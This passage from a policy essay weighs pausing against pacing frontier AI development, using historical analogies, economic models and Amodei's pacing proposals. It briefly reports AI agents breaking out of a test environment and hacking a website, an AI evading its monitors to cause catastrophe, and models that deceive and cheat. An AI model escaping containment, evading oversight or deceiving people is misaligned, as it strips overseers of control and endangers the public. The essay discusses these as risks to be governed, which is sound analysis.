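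Some scientists who wanted tighter rules dislike the policy. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter control of gain-of-function research, said in remarks relayed by 虎嗅网 that it could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply its vague wording. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology thinks the policy will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, and that one of the society's officers would rather spend money on safer laboratories and training.

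The government has now paused this research twice, and neither side can count the accidents the pauses prevented or the vaccines they delayed. Experience gradually corrected the rules for drug approval, but the largest changes to the rules for this research have followed scandals and elections. A panel on AI that couldn't measure its own mistakes would probably have its rules changed for the same reasons.

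### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators can tolerate some mistakes with drugs because they can take a bad one off the market. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, which millions of people had taken, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The withdrawal came far too late for many patients, but it protected later ones. Congress was also able to pass a stronger drug law after thalidomide, whereas nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

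Blame would also work differently for AI regulators. Drug regulators are slow partly because they fear the hearing that follows a disaster, but nobody would be left to hold a hearing after extinction. An official deciding on a powerful AI system might still fear blame for a smaller accident. But concern for her career would give her no extra reason to guard against extinction, while companies and patients could complain about every month of delay. So the FDA's excessive caution is weak evidence that a regulator of advanced AI would be too cautious.

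Scientists had fairly little to lose by stopping in 1974. They competed fiercely for discoveries and prizes, but most worked at universities on public money, and a biologist who waited seven months risked losing a publication. Genentech wasn't founded until 1976. An AI company that waits could lose customers, investors and its best researchers to a rival. NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, which would have little effect on a company that doesn't depend on them. Coordination may be easier in AI in one respect, because the heads of the few leading labs could meet around a table, while Berg had to convene a whole conference.

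The epidemics that people feared in 1974 never came, which is what we would expect whether the fears were groundless or the precautions worked. But after 1978, laboratories did far more of this work under lighter rules and still caused no such epidemic, which suggests that the danger was small and the strictest rules weren't needed. This doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, since nobody had that evidence when Berg's committee called for the pause. Fredrickson warns against using hindsight either to mock the fears or to count the medical discoveries that came later. If a pause in AI prevented a catastrophe, people would see delayed cures and no catastrophe, and many would conclude that the pause had been unnecessary.

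## What is the case for letting progress proceed?

Drug regulators and molecular biologists learned much of what they know about danger from experience. Many people who favour rapid AI development think its developers should learn the same way, by releasing systems, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Others think speed is a moral duty, or that nobody could stop the technology.

### Four versions of the position

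Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, defends what he calls permissionless innovation. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (2017), he defines it as the view that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default". A government may intervene beforehand only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he explains how the law can deal with harms afterwards through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection rules. He contrasts permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, under which developers have to show that a product is safe before anyone may use it. He argues that precaution can fail even at preventing harm, because officials guard against the dangers they have imagined and miss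 those that appear only in use.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) treats speed as a duty, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the resulting deaths "a form of murder". He supports accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". His list of heroes includes BasedBeffJezos, the online name of a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible.

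The charge of murder is hard to take seriously, since it would also apply to anyone who buys a yacht instead of malaria nets. The manifesto also dismisses "existential risk" as one name for a campaign against technology, without giving a reason to think the risk is small. HumanProgress' *The AI Debate* similarly compares fears of AI to H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, in which knowledge brings ruin. The comparison may explain why some people are afraid, but it doesn't show whether their fears are justified.

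The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argue that people have little choice over how fast AI is built. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a "roaring stream flowing into a valley". They argue that people can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the bottom. Their main evidence is that inventions tend to arrive soon after they become possible. In 1886 Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way to smelt aluminium on different sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day.

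In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) points out that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would bring, which included both the scientific revolution and *Mein Kampf*. He thinks the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely, but he would still "take the plunge" and let AI development proceed.

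### The shared argument

Few people hold every part of the case, but it runs roughly like this.

1. Nobody can work out in advance everything a new technology will do, so people make it safe by using it and correcting what goes wrong.
2. When a government forbids a technology, the people it would have helped rarely find out, so governments tend to forbid too much.
3. Many competing developers find and correct mistakes faster than a single authority does.
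4. If some developers hold back, others take the lead, so restraint changes who builds advanced AI more than whether anyone builds it.
5. A pause would drive away the investors who pay for progress, so it might last much longer than anyone intended.
6. So governments should let development go ahead and deal with harms as they appear.

The second step has good support. The history of drug approval showed why officials worry more about people harmed by a bad drug than about people harmed by the lack of a good one. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer calls nuclear power "the ultimate example" of a technology that precaution stifled. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, but nobody can identify which people died because a utility cancelled a reactor.

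Bad rules can also last a long time. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that officials had never updated 68% of US federal regulations. Some of those rules may not have needed updating, but AI changes much faster than most things governments regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that cites Thierer, says the instinct to legislate usually "outruns its justification". This strengthens the case for rules that expire unless a legislature renews them, but it doesn't show that having no rules would be better.

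### If nobody can foresee the effects

Cowen points out that destruction is easier to describe than the many small adjustments that hold a society together. People also tend to become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future from scratch. A reader who is convinced by a nine-step argument that AI will cause extinction should therefore allow for how easy such arguments are to write.

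But the blogger Scott Alexander, replying to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, mocks the leap from "we can't predict anything" to "it'll be fine". The same agnosticism would undermine forecasts that AI will cure cancer. And Cowen isn't entirely agnostic, since he expects the good effects to outweigh the bad considerably. Some dangers are also easier to foresee than a technology's effect on civilisation. An engineer in 1950 could have warned that a particular reactor might melt down, even though nobody could have predicted what nuclear power would do to politics.

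Cowen anticipates the question of whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. In his view, people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and AI at least brings them some benefit. This refutes the idea that a pause would preserve the world as it is, but advanced AI could still be delayed until its safety has been checked.

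### Which mistakes can people learn from?

Thierer likes to quote Wilbur Wright, who said that anyone looking for perfect safety should "sit on a fence and watch the birds". In 1908 Wilbur's brother Orville crashed while demonstrating an aeroplane to the US Army, and his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, died. The brothers traced the crash to a split propeller, returned the next year with an improved machine and completed the trials. Many such lessons made flying very safe.

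Regulation also helped make flying safe. From 1926 the US government licensed pilots and certified aircraft, partly because the industry wanted it to. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* accepts that the record of past technologies is "overwhelmingly positive" but adds that good governance may have greatly reduced the dangers. It also warns that the most important risks may not have appeared yet.

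Trial and error works only if enough people survive the error to correct it. The harms AI might cause differ greatly in this respect.

| Harm | Who would notice | Could people correct it? | Could a court make the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient bad advice | The patient or a doctor | Yes | Yes, if the patient can prove the cause |
| AI agents break into a company's computers | The company, perhaps late | Yes | Yes |
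| A criminal uses AI to shut down a power grid | Everyone | Yes, though not for anyone who died | Only up to what the developer owns |
| A terrorist uses AI to start a pandemic | Everyone, once it had spread | Partly | Hardly at all |
| AI systems take control from humans | Perhaps nobody until too late | Probably not | No |

Liability can make a careless developer compensate the families of people it kills, but it can't compensate the dead. It also adds no further deterrence once the damage exceeds what the company owns. At $10 million per death, the figure Jones used, a company with $1 trillion would run out of money after 100,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 100 million people would cost it no more. A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, or let courts award extra damages after a near miss. Both ideas would improve on ordinary liability, but the legislature would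 have to act before the disaster, and no insurer could pay for extinction.

Thierer himself makes an exception for the worst harms, but he has worded it in two ways. In 2022 he reserved the strictest precautions for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life". In the R Street interview he replaced the "or" with "and". Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but nobody can show that it is immediate or highly probable. His principle could therefore support strict limits on superintelligence under the first wording, while under the second even a 10% chance of killing everyone might not be enough. The "or" makes more sense, because people routinely take precautions against unlikely disasters, as when a family buys a smoke alarm.

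Defenders of trial and error reasonably reply that early failures will be small and will teach people how to prevent large ones. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing and often wrote out their reasoning. People could therefore study the attack in great detail and learn more than any committee could have by speculating in advance.

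People could learn this lesson because the agents failed before they were powerful and left a readable record. Later systems may not fail that early or leave such a record. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI developers, Ralston (2026) warns that systems may soon improve themselves beyond anyone's ability to understand or test them, and that "if we lose control, we may never recover it". Early failures also help only if someone acts on them. A company that finds a fault in its newest model can fix it, or can just patch the symptom because a rival is releasing something next month.

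The other reply is that defences will improve along with the dangers. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In Decker (2026), *Three Points About AI Safety*, he says the most likely route to extinction is an AI that evades its monitors long enough to make biological weapons or convince governments that they are under nuclear attack. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If so, developers have some time to learn from small failures, though Paul Christiano's warning about the same three years suggests otherwise.

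Defence should work best in software, where a company can find a flaw and release a fix within hours. It is harder in biology, because a new pathogen can spread while factories are still making the vaccine. AI monitors may also share the faults of the systems they check, especially if the same company trained both.

Trial and error is therefore a sensible policy for most uses of AI, including most medical ones. For a system that could seize control or help someone start a terrible pandemic, trial and error works only if a smaller failure comes first and developers heed it.

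### Do many developers correct mistakes better?

Andreessen argues that competition forces a seller who makes something bad to improve it or go out of business, whereas a central authority can carry on regardless. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, with the rest going to everyone else. If that holds for AI, developers have less incentive to hurry than would be best for society, even before a regulator slows them down.

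This is a serious argument when applied to AI that does ordinary work. Lawyers notice when a chatbot invents court cases, and they can switch to a better one. But customers can't see whether a model would resist shutdown in circumstances that have never arisen. Developers also wouldn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so Nordhaus's gap between private and public value can make them move too fast as well as too slowly.

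Decker, who opposes a pause, gives a further reason to doubt that more competition means more safety. Monitoring a model during training and delaying a risky release both cost money, and he thinks companies can afford such precautions only if they are well ahead of their rivals and have some market power. On his account, a market with one or two companies comfortably ahead might be safer than the crowded one Andreessen wants, though its prices would probably be higher. Decker's post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, but he says his views are independent of it.

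### Would restraint just hand the lead to someone else?

Barnett and colleagues look for cases in which people gave up a technology that had no good substitute. They exclude nuclear power because coal and gas can replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. They give little weight to the apparent exception, human cloning, because they think it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and people have held back for only one generation.

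The nuclear example supports their case less than it seems to. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them, and treaties and pressure from allies helped persuade some to stop. The telephone example provides little evidence about bans, because neither Bell nor Gray faced one, but it does show that one inventor's restraint achieves little when another is about to file for a patent.

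Barnett and colleagues also concede that "delaying or regulating" a powerful technology may be possible, which is all that most supporters of a pause ask for. A delay could matter a lot if researchers used it to make AI safer. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), a reply to the essay, rejects total determinism and argues that people can still speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones, as Bostrom and Buterin propose. If the development of new technologies really were inevitable, the cures would also arrive eventually, and restraint could only delay them.

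Rivalry between countries is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to slow down. Thierer's 2023 R Street study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls bans and pauses "largely futile" because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance. Cowen would rather not wait for a "more Chinese" version of the problem. Amodei, who wants slower progress, also says pausing is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

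Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes that remark but draws a different conclusion from the same rivalry. The AI Futures Project, for which Eli Lifland writes, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. It therefore favors pausing now to show China that the United States is serious, and trying to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China was determined to race, American labs would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

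A single company could do something similar. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading lab stop training more capable models and resume if others don't follow its example. The lab would lose some of its lead but wouldn't have to give it up for good. The hard part is deciding when the attempt has failed, since rivals may keep training for months while saying they are considering a pause. Irving admits that companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence.

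The rivalry argument is strong against a long pause by one side alone, but much less effective against a short pause with a way out or an agreement that both sides can check. Thierer himself accepts in his study that treaties have helped with some dangers from nuclear and chemical weapons.

### Could a pause become permanent?

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong at the end of November, wolajacy (2026) argues that everyone dies if no one builds superintelligence, and that even a temporary pause might mean it never arrives. In wolajacy's view, two forces drive AI: Moore's law, the long-running tendency of computer chips to improve, and the rapid growth of investment. Investors put in money because they expect progress, and their money produces that progress. A pause would break this loop, and frightened investors might not return.

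This changes the calculation for a pause, because a cautious planner has to allow for the chance that it never ends. Let A be the years of life a person can expect if the pause ends on time, B the years if the launch happens now, and C the years if it never happens. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below

(A − B)/(A − C)

The table shows what the formula gives if a year's pause would cut the extinction risk from 10% to 5%. It covers Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence ends ageing and the more modest case in which superintelligence prevents 18% of deaths.

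| | AI ends ageing | AI prevents 18% of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,260 years | 44.1 years |
| Pause for a year, then launch | 1,298 years | 46.4 years |
| Never launch | 40 years | 40 years |
| Highest acceptable chance that the pause is permanent | 3% | 36% |

If AI would end ageing, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent makes it not worth it for people alive today, although it would halve the extinction risk. If the medical gains are more modest, they should accept the pause unless it is quite likely to become permanent. People who care about future generations could accept a higher chance of a permanent halt in both cases, as long as they think a future without superintelligence is still worth having. wolajacy's slogan is true of each person now living, but not of humanity, which would carry on without superintelligence.

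Katja Grace compares the worry that a halt would be permanent to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. History mostly supports her view. Funding for AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and the field recovered both times. wolajacy accepts that Moore's law would continue. If the cost of computing halved every three years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10 million in 20 years, which a rich university could afford. Irving's version of a pause would also damage investment less, because the lab would move its researchers to safety work and products instead of dismissing them.

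A delay of decades is more plausible than a permanent one. Earlier slumps lasted years, and today's investors have far more money to lose. For a 60-year-old, a 30-year halt is much the same as a permanent one. wolajacy's argument is therefore a good reason to keep a pause short and to tell investors in advance how it will end.

It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can stop AI. If advanced AI is so useful that somebody is bound to build it, investors will come back after a pause. If a single pause could end it for good, people have more control over technology than Barnett and colleagues think. Someone could consistently hold that people can delay AI by decades but never prevent it, but they would have to give up the claim that restraint is futile.

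### Who sets the pace if nobody else does?

Andreessen attacks "unelected, and unaccountable" experts who play God with other people's lives. Critics of the AI companies say much the same about the people who run them. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) write in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology have so far come from the people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power. The claim that superintelligence is inevitable can also serve those people. O'Sullivan (2025) writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that today's technology "prophets" present it as unavoidable and themselves as the only ones who can keep everyone safe from it.

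Those who defend the default respond that company leaders at least face rivals and customers, while a government panel does not. They add that regulation could leave even fewer people in charge, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would bankrupt a newcomer. Thierer calls this a "regulatory moat". Lazar and colleagues, who favor precaution much more than Thierer does, also suspect that rules designed by industry leaders would entrench those leaders' power.

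But customers mostly reward a lab for releasing a better model sooner, and it loses ground to rivals if it waits. These pressures discipline a lazy company much better than a reckless one. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that the White House pushed back when the heads of several leading labs called for slower progress in September. His title suggests he never expected Amodei's plan to work. If leaders who want a slower pace can't get one, they don't fully control the pace. Under the default, a few executives decide what to build, and competition among them largely sets the pace.

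An elected legislature could still openly choose to let progress proceed, and could reverse that choice if things went badly. Lazar and colleagues ask whether there is "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". If there were, the policy would have a mandate that the labs can't give themselves.

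## Why do others say rapid progress needs institutional control?

Most supporters of binding limits on AI would let competition decide which chatbots succeed. They object to leaving the most powerful systems to the market because a lab that rushes keeps the profits while putting everyone at risk.

### A risk nobody pays for

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion can launch a new system today or spend six months making it safer. Launching today would earn an extra $20 billion but add to the risk of extinction. Extinction would wipe out the owners' $1 trillion, so if they think only about money, they should launch whenever the added risk is below 2%.

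The public's limit for added extinction risk is far lower. If a year's delay causes about 6 million deaths, as estimated earlier, launching six months sooner saves about 3 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the earlier launch is expected to save more lives than it takes only if the added risk is below about 0.04%.

| Added risk of extinction | Lab's expected gain | Lives saved by earlier cures | Expected deaths from extinction |
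|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $19.9 billion | 3 million | 0.8 million |
| 0.1% | $19 billion | 3 million | 8 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | 3 million | 80 million |
| 3% | A loss of $10 billion | 3 million | 240 million |

At an added risk of 0.1% or 1%, the lab profits from a launch that would on average kill many more people than it saved. Economists call such harm to other people an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river. The lab's executives would die too, which gives them a motive for caution that the table leaves out. But as in the earlier race model, this motive weakens if they expect a rival to launch anyway.

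Labs could still take too many risks even if they cared only about the public good. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why, and named the problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five well-meaning labs can each build the same system, and each would launch it if the lab estimated the extinction risk at below 5%. Their estimates are 3%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 30%. Four labs hold back, but the most optimistic lab launches and exposes everyone to the risk, even though the average estimate is almost 14%.

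The more labs there are, the more likely at least one has misjudged the danger. Suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful system for a good one, and the same chance of the reverse error. The chance that all five recognise a harmful system is only 33% (0.8⁵), so there is a 67% chance that at least one launches it. The table compares this with two rules that would require the labs to decide together.

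| Rule | Chance of launching a harmful system | Chance of holding back a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab may launch alone | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three of the five must agree | 6% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

The curse also applies to vetoes. If every lab has one, the most pessimistic lab decides for all of them, so a law that gave vetoes to many separate agencies would block a lot of useful medicine. These figures assume that the labs make their mistakes independently, but labs read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If they always made the same mistakes, every rule would give 20%.

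Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others have decided. A lab that sees four competent rivals hold back has reason to suspect its own estimate, but it also has a chance to take their customers. Amodei gives a similar reason for wanting a law as well as promises, writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

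### Would everyone cheat?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joseph Carlsmith (2026) argues that people are too quick to assume a shared slowdown is hopeless because every party would rather break it. Carlsmith, whose six-step estimate of AI risk appeared earlier, now works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself. He imagines two rival countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if the other country does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10%.

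Suppose each country values a surviving world that it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 50, and one they share at 75. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 and holding back is worth about 68. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 20, while rushing with an even chance of winning is worth 35. Each country therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

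In a stag hunt, holding back serves each side's interests as long as the other does too, so an agreement only has to convince each side that the other is holding back. Carlsmith warns that if each government assumes the other will defect, they may bring about the race they feared. He also admits that the model fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government will rush whatever the other does.

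### Why not wait for proof?

Congress strengthened drug regulation after thalidomide had injured thousands of children, but lawmakers can't wait for the equivalent proof about extinction. Carlsmith says that people who admit the danger is realistic but reject any serious restraint are in effect saying that if survival requires slowing down, "our plan is to die". The charge is fair, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible.

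Laws also take time. Congress can take nearly four years to pass one. In the four years before his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

This is a reason to start early, but early rules may target the wrong dangers. Amodei says this has happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policies. He writes that a company that gives itself a fixed list of requirements can easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies. One solution is for legislators to set the goal and let an agency adjust the details, which would again give experts a large part of the decision.

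### Amodei's three essays

Amodei's position changed over 2026 as he became more worried. Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency laws, which require labs to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June he wrote that these laws were no longer enough. Because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, he was convinced that the most capable AI models already posed serious risks to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow soon.

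He proposed regulating these models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release, but only to address those dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

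Amodei wants regulators to review medicines faster. He expects AI to overwhelm them with promising drugs, and suggests they decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests. Faster trials and approval could greatly reduce the harm to patients from slowing AI. If a year's delay in AI delays cures by six months, as the earlier estimate assumed, cutting six months from them would offset that delay. Supporters of faster AI development can fairly reply that regulators should do this anyway, and that patients would benefit even more if AI also arrived sooner.

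The June plan would control which models a lab could release, but not how fast it could build them. In September, after the attack by OpenAI's agents, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed pacing in three steps:

1. Each lab admits embedded evaluators, outsiders who check whether it keeps its safety promises.
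2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

He thought a pause made little sense when campaigners called for one in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Slowing down to study them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use the extra time to study how those faults arise and how to prevent them. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

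At the end of November, Amodei turned pacing into five principles for a law:

1. Labs assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine these models, and the government can block their release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
4. A lab waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
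5. The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The largest change since June is that the government could now step in before a lab tries to release anything. That makes sense if the main worry is AI that builds better AI, because a lab could do that without releasing a product. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and courts to hold careless labs liable even if they have followed the federal rules.

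Amodei still rejects a full pause, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also moved the start of its next training run from November to January to improve its security and safety work.

His company is also one of the leaders in the race he wants to slow. He argues that a leading lab can pull the others towards better habits, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies that a lab that stays in front also pushes its rivals to build faster.

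In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin criticises a related plan in which careful labs would get as far ahead as they can and then use that lead to work on safety. He thinks this is equivalent to a crude race for dominance, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Amodei denies that he wants to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But when most labs think they are the careful ones, even a sincere plan of this kind can speed everyone up.

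### Pace or pause?

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Several researchers have since estimated how much time various measures would add, for example in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | What it would delay | By how long | Source |
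|---|---|---|---|
| Start one training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait 60–90 days | AI that can do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Limit research on new capabilities to 15% of a lab's computing power | Very rapid self-improvement | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

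The waiting periods gain so little time because a lab can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model of AI progress, so they may share the same mistakes. But if they are roughly right, Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would fall well short of the year or two he wants. He would need either a much longer wait or a strong version of his fifth principle.

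These measures would do fairly little harm to patients. On the earlier estimate, a 126-day delay would cause about 2 million deaths, so it would need to lower extinction risk by only about 0.03 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Amodei's waiting period would also let doctors use a new model while the lab waited to use it on AI research. In an example from Larsen and Dean, the share of a lab's computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so medical researchers could use existing models much more.

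The AI Futures Project supports most of the five principles but doesn't think they can replace the immediate pause and joint slowdown with China that it favours. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If research halves the risk each year, two extra years bring it down to 5%, and Amodei's plan looks sensible. If research cuts it by only a tenth each year, the risk after two years is still about 16%.

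Amodei also prefers pacing because researchers learn most from capable models. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers could study those during a pause. He would have to show that researchers need the next generation as well. He could argue that more capable models will have faults that today's don't, but building those models also creates the danger.

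Olle Häggström thinks slowing down isn't enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop. After Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he had been too generous in describing the September plan as slowing to 50 km/h, and that 85 was closer. The comparison works if the danger depends only on how far AI has advanced. It works less well if researchers can make AI safer as they develop it, and it leaves out sick people who might benefit from faster progress.

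In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. He prefers pacing because governments could speed up when they felt secure and slow down when they didn't. But pacing is harder to define than a pause. Leicht says that no one knows what it means in practice, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a good one soon.

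Katja Grace thinks too little control would do far more harm than too much. She worries less about getting the rules exactly right, because a bad rule will usually just slow AI down by accident. Her comparison holds only if the risk is large enough. On the earlier estimate, ten years of needless delay would cause about 60 million deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a 0.75% chance of extinction. If control cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would be well worth even a needless ten-year delay. But if the total risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, ten years is too long unless future generations also count. Delay would also do much more harm if AI could end ageing.

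Pacing may even appeal to people who want AI quickly. Rao (2026) writes in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a soldiers' saying that careful movement saves time because it avoids mistakes. In AI, the most damaging mistake short of a catastrophe might be an accident that turned the public against the technology. Suppose racing carries a 30% chance of an accident that leads governments to ban new models for ten years, an expected loss of three years. A patient who cares only about getting a cure soon should then accept a two-year slowdown that prevents the accident. If the chance of such a ban is below 20%, the slowdown loses more time than it saves.

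American officials may also be able to slow AI development without losing to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States' main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more of them. Parrack therefore thinks pacing may slow the country's overall progress little, if at all. That depends on the United States keeping its advantage, which could shrink if export controls on chips failed or if China pooled its computing power and American companies couldn't pool theirs.

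### How control can go wrong

Even a justified pause could leave the world worse off if governments designed it badly. In his paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. For example, a pause might come too early, and people might then decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Carlsmith similarly worries about a political backlash that brings no gain in safety.

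Governments can reduce this danger by preparing to slow down before they need to. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". They could pass laws that let them order a slowdown, learn to track large collections of AI chips, and agree on which test results would make them act. Patients would lose little until governments used these powers. Agreeing on the test results is the difficult part, because a threshold that is too strict causes needless delay and one that is too loose may lead governments to act too late.

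A pause could also lead to a large, sudden jump in AI capability when it ends, because chips would keep improving while labs stopped training larger models. If the computing power available to a lab quadruples every year, as in Gan's model, a lab that waits three years can then train with 64 times as much. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

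Pacing reduces this problem because capabilities keep rising, but in smaller steps. After a full pause, regulators could achieve a similar effect by gradually raising the limit on training. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends moving slowly through the "critical windows", the periods when work to reduce risk does the most good. That would waste less time than an equally long delay at the wrong stage, though nobody can be sure when such a window will open.

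Restraint may also help the least careful developers. If a law binds only some labs or countries, work can move to places with weaker rules. Even a global agreement becomes harder to enforce over time, because inspectors can look for large data centres but can't easily see researchers inventing better algorithms. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a secret project could match today's largest training run after five years with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Carlsmith thinks this could severely limit how long a pause lasts.

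Export controls on chips and better protection against theft would slow the less careful developers, and Amodei wants both. Regulators could also lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. But a lower limit would eventually apply to universities and hospitals, and inspectors would have to search many more buildings. A pause is therefore better at giving safety researchers a few more years than at keeping dangerous AI out of reach permanently.

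Some controls might outlast the danger that justified them. Bostrom fears that governments would build a powerful system to enforce a pause and then move towards totalitarian rule. The expiry dates suggested earlier would help. But if a law expired after two years, AI development could restart before anyone had made it safe, simply because the legislature was deadlocked. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a review well before the deadline, or by relaxing the law in stages.

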